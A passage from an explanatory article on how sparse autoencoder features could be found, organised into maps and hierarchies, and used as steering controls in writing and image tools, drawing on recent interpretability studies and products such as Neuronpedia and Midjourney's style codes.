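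Sometimes no single feature matches the concept, so *MAxBench* (2026) selects several of the features that best separate positive examples from negative ones. Baker's method for image generators also selects a group, and makes its own examples. Given the word "horse", a program generates pictures of horses and of other things, and a second model marks where the horse is in each picture. The program ranks features by how much larger their share of the total activation is on horses than on the other objects. It then looks for the smallest group, up to 64 features, that can tell horse from background at least 95% as accurately as the whole dictionary can. According to Baker, this takes 2,000 to 9,000 times less computation than some alternatives. A user would only have to type a word, and could adjust the group with a single control.

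### Starting from the user's own text

Someone who can't name a quality may still be able to point to a text that has it. A program can run that text through the model and list the active features. This usually reduces a million candidates to about a hundred per word, but the order of the list then matters a great deal. Listing the strongest features first is the obvious choice, but often a poor one.

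The guide to Neuronpedia uses an example sentence about how Dickens's *Great Expectations* treats wealth and class. When a user selects the two words of the title and searches again, the top result is a feature that is active on the word "Great", which is accurate but doesn't help the user. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examines 3.5 million features from five models and finds that such features, which respond to one word and its variants, are concentrated in the first layer. Searching only later layers should therefore remove many of them from the results.

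Other uninformative features activate strongly nearly everywhere. In *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, Lin (2025), the creator of Neuronpedia, explains that the marker a model places before a text can have activations high enough to obscure the other results. Lin added a switch that hides this marker and a slider that hides features with a high activation density. Raw strengths are also hard to compare because features differ in their normal range.

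Search engines have a similar problem with words such as "the", and solve it by giving rare words more weight. An interface could do the same by multiplying a feature's activation by the logarithm of 1 divided by its density. A feature with an activation of 20 that is active on half of all tokens would score 20 × log₁₀(2), or about 6. One with an activation of 8 that is active on a thousandth of tokens would score 8 × log₁₀(1,000), or 24, and would rank first.

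Selecting for rarity can also hide the feature a user wants. To find a feature for words that begin with "z", Lin had to raise the limit on density (how often a feature is active), because a general feature is active more often than one for "zebra". The feature Lin found was active on all 427 z-words in a Scrabble list. A feature for formal tone is presumably common too, and someone editing a letter is more likely to want it than one for zebras. Neuronpedia lets users sort by density, by highest activation or by the number of tokens on which a feature is active. The default is the number of tokens, which works well for topics. For a passage about Magna Carta, the top result was a feature for "historical references", active on 14 tokens.

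A person who wants to change a text needs features ranked in yet another order, by what each one does to the output. In *AxBench*, the features that were best at detecting concepts were slightly worse at producing them than the features with matching labels, scoring 0.157 against 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a method that selects features by their effect on the model's output instead, which nearly tripled the steering score on *AxBench*'s concepts for Gemma 2 9B. So even if they use the same dictionary, a highlighting tool should rank features by how well they detect a concept, and a rewriting tool should rank them by their effect on the output.

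For a particular sentence, a program could switch off each active feature in turn and measure how much the model's next prediction changes. With a hundred active features, that takes a hundred extra runs, which is practical for a sentence but slow for a long document. This method tests only features that are already active, so a writer who wants to add wistfulness to a dry paragraph would do better to paste in a wistful paragraph by someone else and choose from its features.

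### Filtering a collection

People can also use features to filter a collection of texts. In *Tour the Latent Estate*, the developer enjalot presents Latent Scope, a tool that embeds each item in a collection and uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features of each embedding. A single search bar lets people look for similar items, choose a cluster or filter by a feature. The demonstrations run in a web browser, and one uses a collection of dad jokes. Choosing the feature "cattle and bovine animals" leaves only the jokes in which it is active.

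A keyword search for "cow" would miss a joke about a heifer, and a similarity search would return a ranked list with no clear place to stop. A feature filter gives a definite set, and its label describes what users have selected. Filtering also requires less of the feature than a slider does, because the feature only has to detect cattle, and a mistake shows up as a joke about something else. The developer reports no user tests, and filters would miss some passages, as highlighting does. Still, filtering may be the easiest use of features to understand, because people can read the results.

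### Hiding features that don't work

Search works better when the catalogue contains fewer bad features. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, give each feature two scores and remove the worst-scoring ones. Their main test uses a dictionary of 65,536 features for the image encoder of CLIP, a model that links pictures and text.

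The interpretability score starts from a list of 1,197 visual concepts. A separate CLIP model rates how well each concept fits each image in a large set. The program compares these ratings with a feature's activations on the same images, names the feature after the best-matching concept, and uses the closeness of the match as the score. For steerability, the program sets the feature to a high value while LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, describes a blank white image in one word. The steerability score is the similarity in meaning between that word and the feature's name. A feature named "bathroom" produced the word "bathroom", while one named "chocolate syrup" produced "cookie".

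Counting a score as high if it is above average, the features divide as follows:

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| High interpretability | 13,022 (19.9%) | 12,348 (18.8%) |
| Low interpretability | 23,763 (36.3%) | 16,403 (25.0%) |

Less than a fifth of the features are above average on both interpretability and steerability. Of all the features, 38.7% are high on interpretability and 43.9% on steerability, so about 17% would be high on both if the scores were unrelated. The actual share is barely higher, so a clear name is almost no evidence that a feature will work as a control. The share rose to 29.1% when Kulkarni and colleagues lowered the bar for steerability to the average for CLIP's own neurons.

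The researchers add the two scores together, keep the best 30,000 features and delete the rest. This makes the dictionary's copies of the activations less accurate, because the deleted features contribute to them. On average, switching off a feature from the worst group damages the copy about four times as much as switching off one from the best. To repair the damage, Kulkarni and colleagues train a *concept bottleneck*, a small set of extra features, each assigned a concept in advance. The combined system is called the concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder, or CB-SAE. CLIP classified photographs with 73.8% accuracy using the CB-SAE's copies, compared with 74.1% using the original dictionary's.

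The new features also fill gaps. The original dictionary had a feature for 96.3% of the 1,197 visual concepts but for only 28.0% of a list of 20,000 common English words. The second figure exaggerates the problem because many common words don't describe anything visible. Still, if the dictionary has no feature for a user's word, even a good search won't find one. With CB-SAE, a designer can supply a list of the concepts that users are likely to want. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where four of the researchers work, suggests that for a scientific experiment the list could contain physical states and conditions. Adding a concept later means training again, so the method suits a company with a settled list better than a user who wants to add a concept on the spot.

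Pruning can remove features for patterns that have no name, a loss that accuracy doesn't measure. Such a feature can't match any concept on the list well, so it gets a low interpretability score and is more likely to be removed. Many of the 16,403 features that are unclear but steer well could be of this kind. A catalogue could instead keep the whole dictionary, so that the copies stay as accurate as before, and hide weak features from the search results unless a user asks for them.

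A catalogue would also need separate scores for each model it controls. Kulkarni and colleagues compared the steerability of 1,329 concepts in LLaVA and in UnCLIP, an image generator, and found a correlation of only 0.06, although the two models used different versions of CLIP. 30,000 features are still too many to browse, since spending ten seconds on each would take 83 hours.

### Sharing what people find

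Once one person has found a good feature, others should be able to reuse it without repeating the search. In *Synthesizer for thought*, Lee proposes a shared library of features for narrative voice, tone and figurative language, which writers could download and apply to their own work. Lee compares it to the filters that photographers sell one another and to NPM, a public collection of reusable code. People already share prompts such as "Explain this to me like Richard Feynman", which Lee calls "writing filters". Lee expects features to combine more cleanly than instructions in a prompt, but doesn't test this.

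Researchers have a small version of such a library. According to Neuronpedia's *Lists & Embed Lists*, users can save features from different models in one list, title it, describe each feature in their own words and share the link. One example is a list of "movie sentiment" features from GPT-2 Small. Someone who has used a feature could write a description that is more helpful than an automatic label, because they can say what the feature is good for and what goes wrong when it is used.

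The closest thing in a consumer product is the numbered style in Midjourney, an image generator. According to Midjourney's *Style Reference*, adding "--sref" and a number to a prompt gives the picture a particular look. The same number can be used with any prompt. Users can also set the style's strength from 0 to 1,000 and mix several styles. A number such as 2954650647 doesn't describe the style, so people can judge it only by its pictures.

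At first, users found styles largely by luck. nijijourney's *How to use sref random* (2024) introduced a command that picks a random style and shows its number so the user can keep it. That year, Tom's Guide's *Midjourney needs a 'style catalog' to help solve its biggest problem* described the search for a good style as "a constant round of trial and error". Users began making their own catalogues. Midlibrary's *The Future of Reference Styles* says that its collection opened in January 2025 with over 2,800 hand-picked codes and has since grown to more than 3,900.

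Midjourney now has its own catalogue, the Style Explorer. People can browse random or popular styles, search for a word such as "anime", find styles similar to one they like, and save their favourites. One click applies a style to the user's current prompt. This tests the style better than a gallery does, because it shows the style on the picture the person is trying to make.

People who can't describe the style they want can build one in Midjourney's Style Creator by clicking on sample images that have the right look. The program learns from both the chosen and the unchosen images, and after each round it produces new previews and a new style code. Most styles settle after 5 to 10 rounds and change only slightly after 15. The user can reuse the code, and never has to type a description or read a label. The same approach would be slower for prose, because comparing twelve paragraphs takes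 much longer than comparing twelve pictures.

Midjourney's *Style Explorer V1* says that the codes "sample randomly from the continuous latent space of all styles", so each code is a point that combines colour, medium, texture and lighting, rather than a feature from a dictionary. A user who likes a code's lighting but not its colours can't separate the two, whereas a good dictionary of features might allow it. The codes show that many people will collect and share opaque numbers if each comes with pictures and is easy to try. Midjourney changed the system behind the codes between versions 6 and 7, and older numbers may no longer give the same look unless the user adds a setting that brings back the earlier system. A library of features would have the same problem unless someone kept the old models and dictionaries running.

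## Organising features into maps and hierarchies

To search for a feature, users need a starting point, such as a word, a sample of text or a code someone has shared. They can browse without one, by looking over a map of features or opening one category after another as in an online shop, and may come across a pattern they would never have thought to look for.

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discoveries of this kind. They sort tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. When someone wants a model to flatter less, flattery is the input, and simpler methods tend to work better. When someone wants to know what makes people click on a headline, the concept is the output. That concept can be a familiar one. Everyone understands surprise, but a researcher may not know beforehand that it predicts clicks.

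Mistakes also do less harm in discovery than in a slider, which depends on its feature every time someone moves it. Once a feature has suggested that surprise matters, the researcher can label the surprising headlines by other means and test the idea on them without using the feature again.

But nobody browses features in these examples. For the headlines, a program selected the features that best predicted clicks, and a language model labelled only those. This works because a program can count clicks. A novelist looking for an unusual tone has no such measure and would have to browse the features. The headline results are not evidence that people can find what they want this way.

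### Flat maps

The most common kind of map is a scatter plot with one dot per feature. A program called UMAP usually places the dots. It first finds each feature's nearest neighbours in the original space of thousands of dimensions and gives each neighbouring pair a weight, which is higher for closer pairs. It then moves the dots around the page, pulling together pairs with high weights and pushing other dots apart, until the arrangement settles. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes an early map of this kind, made in 2023 from dictionaries of different sizes. Features for related concepts ended up in the same regions.

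*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out two problems with these maps. One is overplotting, where dots cover one another. An ordinary 1,920 by 1,080 screen has about 2.1 million pixels, so a million features would get about two pixels each, with no room for labels.

The other problem is that flat maps distort distances. At most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance from one another, compared with 5,121 points in a space of 5,120 dimensions. If ten features are all equally similar, any flat map will make some pairs look closer than others. Yan and colleagues found a case of distortion among three features for music albums. Two of them were nearest neighbours in latent space, but UMAP had distorted how close they were. Directions on such a map also have no fixed meaning, so a user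 can't move in a set direction to find, say, more formal features.

### Grouping by label or by direction

Before drawing a map, a designer has to decide what makes two features similar. A program can compare their labels, using the same kind of embedding as a search by meaning, or their directions in latent space. The two methods can give different results. When Yan and colleagues looked up "fox", they kept finding a feature for Fox News, whose nearest neighbour by direction was a feature for wolves. A map based on labels would probably put Fox News beside other broadcasters, where most people would look for it.

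Maps based on labels are easier to read because neighbours have similar names, but they reproduce every mistake in the labels. The feature for "under someone's belt" that was labelled "belt" would appear among the clothing features. A map based on directions would avoid this, and could help find such mistakes, since a label that doesn't fit its neighbours is worth checking. However, readers may not see why features with similar directions are related.

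### Concept Explorer

One remedy for overplotting is to show a few features at first and the rest on request. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) describes Concept Explorer, a tool that does this and groups features by label. It uses HUMAP, a layered version of UMAP. The bottom layer contains every feature, and each layer above it contains a smaller selection, called landmarks.

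To choose the landmarks, the program takes a random walk from feature to feature. It uses the same weights between neighbours as UMAP, and turns them into probabilities:

T_ij = p_ij / (sum of p_im over all neighbours m of i)

Here p_ij is the weight between features i and j, and T_ij is the probability of stepping from i to j. If a feature has three neighbours with weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, the walk moves to them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. After many walks, the program counts how often the walks visited each feature. The most visited features, which tend to lie in the middle of large groups, become the landmarks of the next layer up.

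The program then has to decide how far apart to draw the landmarks. It records the neighbourhood of features around each one in a table, R, with one column per landmark, and computes:

S = 1 − RᵀR / max(RᵀR)

RᵀR compares every pair of columns in R and gives a higher number when two neighbourhoods overlap more. Suppose, in the simplest case, that R contains a 1 for each feature in a landmark's neighbourhood and a 0 for the rest. Landmark A covers features 1 to 4, B covers 3 to 6, and C covers 7 to 10. A and B share two features, A and C share none, and the largest number in RᵀR is 4, the overlap of a landmark with itself. S is therefore 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 for A and B, and 1 for A and C. Marcílio-Jr and Eler call S a similarity, but it works as a distance, because 0 means the most overlap and 1 means none. UMAP then uses these numbers to draw each layer.

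Each landmark also has a region of influence, the set of features in the layer below that random walks connect to it. To drill down, the user selects a landmark, and the program redraws the map with only the features in its region. Larger circles mark larger regions. Small circles and dots far from any group may represent rare concepts. A side panel shows the selected feature's label and the passages that activate it most strongly.

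Marcílio-Jr and Eler demonstrate the tool on 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small language model. GPT-5 mini labelled each feature using the 16 passages that activated it most strongly. In a cluster about punctuation, the researchers found features for the ends of sentences and a rarer one for dashes and list markers. Opening one landmark elsewhere showed 20 features, which separated into programming symbols, placeholders and list separators. The researchers report no user study.

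Their examples also show how labelling mistakes can spread to a map. The labelling prompt marked each active word with double angle brackets, and some labels describe those brackets as if they belonged to the text, such as one about words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The placeholders that appeared when the landmark was opened include the same brackets, so part of that group was probably a by-product of the prompt. At least six other labels in the published list describe decorative symbols that mark menus, lists or headings. The map groups these features, but a person who reached them would have little basis for choosing between them.

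### The arithmetic of drilling down

A hierarchy makes a large catalogue much faster to look through. If each level offers 20 choices, four levels can hold 20⁴ = 160,000 features and five can hold 3.2 million, so a million features need five levels. A user going from the top level to a single feature reads at most 100 labels, which takes a couple of minutes.

Mistakes add up in the same way. Suppose a user picks the right branch 90% of the time at each level, independently of the other levels, and never goes back. The chance of reaching the target is then:

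0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Four users in ten would end up in the wrong place, and many of them would conclude that the feature doesn't exist. For 90% of users to reach the target, each choice would have to be right about 98% of the time. A back button would help only users who notice they have made a wrong choice.

Labels like those in existing catalogues seem unable to reach 98% accuracy. The top levels are the hardest to label, because a label there has to cover everything underneath it. In Concept Explorer, a landmark is an ordinary feature with an ordinary label, so its label describes that feature instead of the whole group. A landmark for dashes might lead to 19 features that have nothing to do with dashes. Writing a separate label for each region, from a sample of its features, would be an easy improvement.

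### Starting from chosen ideas

Showing fewer features would also mean the hierarchy needs fewer levels. SAE Semantic Explorer, built by Yan and colleagues, displays only features whose labels are similar enough to a concept on a list the user loads (by default, a cosine similarity above 0.5). The researchers tried it on 26 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, one per layer, with about 65,000 features each. One of their two lists has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories such as food and mammals, and the other has 1,683 academic subjects.

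With the everyday list, a user would choose a category, a concept and then a feature. If each choice is right 90% of the time, three choices reach the target 73% of the time, compared with 59% for five. People chose and named the categories, so the first two choices should also be easier than choosing between landmarks.

To deal with distortion, Yan and colleagues add a second view called a ball mapper graph. The program draws balls of a fixed radius around selected features in latent space until the balls cover every displayed feature. Each ball appears as a circle, and a line joins two circles if their balls share a feature. By default, the program shrinks the radius until no ball holds more than five features. Two features in the same circle are therefore close in latent space, wherever UMAP places them. One circle contained features for sugar, honey and bees, and linked the food region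 to the animal region. Another part of the graph formed a path from mathematics to computer science.

A list of known concepts excludes anything nobody thought to put on it, which removes the main reason for browsing. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the selection also depends on the labels, and they report no tests with users. The approach may still suit a writing tool, because a company could supply a list of a few hundred qualities of prose, and writers could come across ones they had forgotten or never thought of using.

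Another approach is to give the directions on the map a meaning. *Methods for Latent Space Interpretation via In-the-loop Fine-Tuning* (Wen, 2025), an MIT graduate thesis, presents ConceptAxes, a framework that uses fine-tuning, sparse autoencoders and dimensionality reduction to produce axes for high-level ideas in an embedding model. In a simple version, a program might arrange letters by formality from left to right and by warmth from bottom to top. A letter at the lower right would be formal and rather cold, and anyone could see that moving it up would make it friendlier. Wen suggests using the framework for creative exploration and for getting an overview of large collections of text.

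With named axes, users know what each direction on the map means, and two axes are within the three or four dimensions that Lee thinks people can manage. But the map shows only two ideas at a time, and somebody has to choose them. It also works better for arranging texts than features, so it suits someone who has found the qualities they care about and wants to compare drafts.

### Splitting and absorption

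All these tools organise features after training. A dictionary may also have its own hierarchy, with general features for food or music and narrower ones for potatoes or jazz. If so, a program could build the categories from the features themselves.

*Feature splitting*, the tendency of features to divide as a dictionary grows, seemed a natural way to arrange features in a hierarchy. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text. A catalogue could list the general feature as a heading, with the other three beneath it.

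The general feature may disappear, or it may develop gaps through the same absorption that affects highlighting. In a hierarchy, absorption can stop the feature used as a heading from responding to things listed under it.

Both effects follow from the penalty on active features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and would need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, and would need only one. If "blue" and "square" are directions of length one at right angles, and λ is 0.1, the two separate features each have a strength of 1 and the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A single "blue square" feature needs a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 0.14. Both options reconstruct the input perfectly, so training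 favours the combined feature, although the separate ones would be far more useful for turning a red thing blue.

More recent results suggest that a larger dictionary can recover the headings. Garg, Kenny Peng and Kleinberg tested how well single features could detect words that begin with "a", and narrower groups such as words that begin with "ab". As the dictionary grew, detection of the general group first got worse, as expected from splitting, and then improved at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they let the small dictionaries use as many active features per text as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore result mostly from allowing too few features to be active at once, a limit that a designer can change.

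They also looked for pairs of a general and a narrower feature that were active on the same texts, and found 114,762 in a dictionary of 131,072 features for one of Google's embedding models. Some pairs form chains of categories that people would expect, such as food to potatoes to hash browns, or music to jazz to John Coltrane. But since there are fewer pairs than features, at least 16,310 features have no parent, and a catalogue based on these pairs alone would have at least that many top-level entries.

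Image models contain similar levels. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared features of the model DINOv2 with the categories of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For each feature, they found the smallest category containing everything it was active on, and calculated how much of that category it covered. One feature in a middle layer was active on seven kinds of bird, 12% of those in ImageNet. In a later layer, 90 of the dictionary's 12,288 features (under 1%) covered a whole category, such as whales, warships, or sharks and rays, so most features in a catalogue would still need to be organised another way.

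### Building the hierarchy into training

Researchers can also train a dictionary to keep its general features. A *Matryoshka* sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. The first few thousand features have to reconstruct the activations reasonably well by themselves, and so does each larger group that includes them, up to the full set. The smallest group has to cover broad patterns because it can't rely on narrow features elsewhere in the dictionary. However, the nesting doesn't record which narrow feature belongs under which broad one.

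Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, make that link explicit. Their dictionary has a top level of general features, each with its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 children. In simplified form, the copy of the activations is:

x̂ = sum over active parents j of (z_j d_j + c_j)

Here z_j is the parent's strength, d_j is its direction, and c_j is what its active child adds. For example, "corgi" would be "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. A child can be active only if its parent is, and each parent can have only one active child at a time. The loss also includes a small penalty for errors in the copy that the parents produce without their children, which pushes the parents to be useful on their own.

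The researchers trained such dictionaries on a billion sets of activations from Gemma 2 2B, taken while it processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. One parent feature was active on words about marriage, including Hindi and Serbian words for a wedding. Its children included features for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Another parent, for question words, had children for "what", "where" and "who".

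Absorption was lower than in an ordinary dictionary and increased more slowly as the dictionary grew. Fewer features were duplicated across languages. For 1,000 English passages and their French translations, the researchers compared the eight strongest features on the last word. They report that the two versions shared about 3.8 of the eight, compared with 3.1 for an ordinary dictionary. The improvement is modest, and a French speaker and an English speaker looking for the same idea would still often find different features.

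Muchane and colleagues did not test their hierarchy on people, and some of it would confuse them. For example, a feature for airports has children for airports in the United States, the size of an airport, and the word "airport", which are different kinds of category. The top level is also very large. The version with the airport feature has about 16,000 parents, so a user given 20 choices a level would need four choices just to reach a parent. Built-in hierarchies therefore improve the last step of browsing, where near-duplicates are the main problem, but users still need maps and lists for the earlier steps.

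### Features that form a curve

Some groups of features have an order that isn't a hierarchy. Leask and colleagues note that features for the days of the week form a cycle in a dictionary for GPT-2. Listing them as seven unrelated entries, or alphabetically under one heading, would hide that cycle.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that many visual concepts are like this. Their best example comes from InceptionV1, the image network with the neuron for cats and cars. It has a well-known family of neurons that respond to curves at different angles, and ordinary sparse autoencoders also produce a separate feature for each range of angles. When Fel and colleagues instead trained a *block-sparse* dictionary, in which each entry is a small group of directions, a single entry covered curves at every angle from 0 to 360 degrees.

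Each entry has several numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. The point's distance from zero gives the strength of the concept, and its position gives the variety. An entry of (3, 4) has a strength of √(3² + 4²) = 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees, while (4, 3) has the same strength but an angle of about 37 degrees. In an entry for the direction of light, the angle might correspond to where the light comes from. Real entries are more complicated. The one for curves combined several repeating patterns, and the three largest accounted for 89% of its variation.

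The researchers tested the method on artificial data built from circles, spheres and other shapes, where the right answer was known. Block-sparse dictionaries recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, on average, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53% because it broke the shapes into pieces. In the image model DINOv3, concepts typically had two to four dimensions, even when the dictionary allowed up to 16. These concepts included shadows, lighting, and a gradual change from cabbage to cauliflower.

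If concepts in language models have similar shapes, a catalogue could replace a long list of fragments with one familiar control, much as image editors offer a colour wheel instead of a thousand named colours. The typical size that Fel and colleagues found is encouraging, because two dimensions fit on a wheel or a square pad, and three fit on a pad with a slider beside it. Each entry would still need a label for the whole concept and for a few points along the curve. Labelling a block automatically would be harder than labelling a single direction, because the label has to describe what changes as well as what stays the same.

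### Different features from the same data

All of these catalogues rest on the assumption that there is a stable set of features to organise, which Leask and colleagues doubt. They call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete (no features are missing) and atomic (no feature is a combination of others). They find that dictionaries are neither complete nor atomic.

Researchers tested whether smaller feature dictionaries were complete by adding features from larger ones. Some of the added features helped the smaller dictionary reconstruct the model's activations more accurately, which means it had missed something. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary half its size had nothing similar.

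One way to test whether features can be broken down further is to train a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. In GPT-2, this described 49,152 features as combinations of 2,304 simpler ones, about four per feature. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as scientists, famous people, Germany, and words beginning with a capital E. A model given only the labels of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdowns leave a lot out.

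If a feature for Einstein belongs under both "scientists" and "Germany", a tree is the wrong structure for a catalogue, because it forces the designer to choose one. Tags would allow both. Users could select "scientists" and "Germany" in either order, as they filter hotels by price and location, and could easily undo a wrong choice. Nobody appears to have tried this with end users.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They found that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting weights learn many different features, even with the same model and the same data in the same order. They paired the features of two dictionaries as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In dictionaries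 of 32,768 features for the small model Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Even across nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any other. Some unmatched features had good labels, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A model may therefore represent a pattern that a user can't find in a catalogue.

Others have replied that the unstable features matter less than one would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared. Most features reappeared nearly every time or almost never. The stable ones carried most of the information. Removing a given number of them did far more damage to the dictionaries' copies of the layer's activity, and to the model's predictions, than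 removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also less interesting, since 39% of their labels mentioned a "substring", or fragment of a word, compared with 11% for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features as a group occupy much the same region of latent space in every dictionary. Each training run seems to divide that region differently. This fits the idea that some features are fragments of a larger shape, although the researchers did not show that the shapes are curves.

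The amount of training data also affects which features a dictionary learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the dictionary's copies of the model's activations were nearly as accurate, but only 2% of the features matched. A developer who checks only the accuracy of the copies would miss this difference in features.

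The results are easier to compare side by side:

| Study | What differed between dictionaries | Share of features that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Random start (Pythia 160M, 32,768 features) | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Random start (Llama 3 8B, 131,072 features) | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Random start (GPT-2, 16,384 features) | About 75% on average |
| Garg and coauthors | Size (4,096 features and five larger dictionaries) | About 70% in all five |
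| Garg and coauthors | Training texts (16,384 features) | 26% to 59% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Amount of data (50 million and 500 million tokens, Gemma 2 2B) | 29% |

Part of the spread comes from differences between the tests. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test to pass than the one Paulo and Belrose used. The models and types of autoencoder also differ, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries had less in common. Garg and coauthors worked with embedding models, so their figures may not hold for models that generate text. The evidence suggests that most dictionaries share a core of features, while many other features depend on how the training went.

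An end user needs less stability than a scientist does, because a catalogue of features can be useful without being complete or the only possible one. Instability becomes a nuisance when the catalogue changes. If a company retrained its dictionary and only 42% of the features survived, someone with ten saved favourites could expect to lose about six. UMAP can also arrange the same features differently each time it runs, so users would have to relearn the map.

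A developer can reduce this problem by training several dictionaries and giving priority to the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates, and used the most stable ones to start a new dictionary. After brief further training, it reproduced the model's activity almost as accurately as an ordinary dictionary. This took only a modest number of runs, and the features that dropped out were mainly word fragments and punctuation, which few writers would want on a slider. If a saved favourite does disappear, a program could offer the feature with the closest direction in the new dictionary, provided the underlying model has not changed.

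## How a feature becomes a control, and whether its label predicts the effect

A program turns a feature into a control by changing the model's activations while the model is writing. In the best-known demonstration, in May 2024, Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, one of millions in its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and briefly let the public chat with the altered model. The model brought up the bridge in answers on almost any subject, so the feature's effect was in line with its label.

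A writing tool has to meet a higher standard, because someone who drags a slider called "nautical" wants ships added to their paragraph and everything else left intact. Whether that happens depends on how the program changes the feature, by how much, and whether the label describes how the feature affects the output as well as what activates it.

### Three ways to change a feature

The simplest method is addition:

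x′ = x + c · d

Here x is the list of activations, d is the feature's direction with length one, and c is the strength. The program usually adds c times d to x at every token, and the later layers use the result, x′. The amount added is the same however strong the feature already is, so adding 5 takes it from 0 to 5 in one paragraph and from 8 to 13 in another.

Clamping sets the feature to a fixed value, α. As *Steering LLMs?* describes it, the program first runs the activations through the sparse autoencoder and records the error, e = x − x̂, which is everything the dictionary's copy misses. It then replaces one feature activation with α, decodes the result, and adds the error back. Without that last step, the model would lose whatever the dictionary had failed to capture. Since only one feature activation has changed, the whole procedure reduces to:

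x′ = x + (α − f) · d

where f is the feature's original activation. Clamping therefore moves the activations along the same line as addition and differs only in how far. If the feature is at 3, clamping it to 5 adds 2. This suits a slider, because each position always stands for the same value.

In Prism, Lee added a third method, which he called feature gradients. The program lists the activation it wants for every feature: the original value for all of them except the one the user is changing. It starts from the result of addition, then adjusts the activations in small steps (500 by default in Lee's code) to make this as small as possible:

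average over all features j of (f_j(x′) − t_j)²

Here f_j(x′) is the activation of feature j after the edit, and t_j is its target. Unlike the other methods, this one can move the activations in any direction that helps. It is practical in Prism, where one list of numbers represents a whole sentence, but a language model that writes token by token would need a new search at every token.

### Interference between features

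Lee wanted a third method because feature directions overlap. If two directions of length one have a cosine of 0.3, adding 5 along one also adds 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 along the other. Lee's example is a feature for the US government and another for economics, two subjects that often occur together. A model may therefore give them overlapping directions, and a strong push towards government would then also push towards economics.

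Feature gradients can cancel the overlap. To raise the first feature by 5 and leave the second unchanged, the program would add about 5.49 along the first direction and subtract 1.65 along the second. The first feature then rises by 5.49 − 0.3 × 1.65 = 5, and the second by 0.3 × 5.49 − 1.65 = 0.

Most pairs of features overlap far less. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude, so adding 5 along one changes the other by 0.07. Related features can overlap more. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines three features of a small Qwen model, chosen partly because their directions were nearly at right angles. Even so, a feature for the philosophy of mind and another for wonder had a cosine of 0.24. At a strength of 500, which is moderate for that model, turning up one adds about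 118 along the other.

Lee applied all three methods to the same two sentences about research on software, using the feature for nautical terms:

| Method | From the first sentence | From the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "This research investigates the future of knowledge representation" | "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers" |
| Addition | "Her research investigates the development of shipboard knowledge" | "navigate faster and more dreamily" |
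| Clamping | "This research venture investigates the representation of human knowledge" | "more proficient and more brilliant navigators" |
| Feature gradients | "This research lab investigates the development of maritime exploration" | "better thinkers and more prolific swimmers" |

Addition changed the wording most, and feature gradients changed it least, even keeping the rhythm of the ending. Lee expected clamping to be cleaner than addition because the autoencoder has learned to separate overlapping features. But with the error added back, both methods move along the same line, so the difference between those two rows probably comes from the step size or an implementation detail.

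All three versions also introduce a woman. She appears later with clamping and feature gradients than with addition, when "She" replaces "I" in the second sentence. The feature-gradient version also drops the software, which clamping kept. Holding the other features steady evidently doesn't preserve the meaning. The dictionary may have no feature for some of what the writer wanted to keep, and the model that turns the numbers back into text can introduce other changes.

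After hundreds of edits, Lee thought addition worked best for broad qualities such as topic and voice, where related features should change together. He thought feature gradients worked best for precise changes such as adding a number. He did not test this systematically.

### Too weak, then too strong

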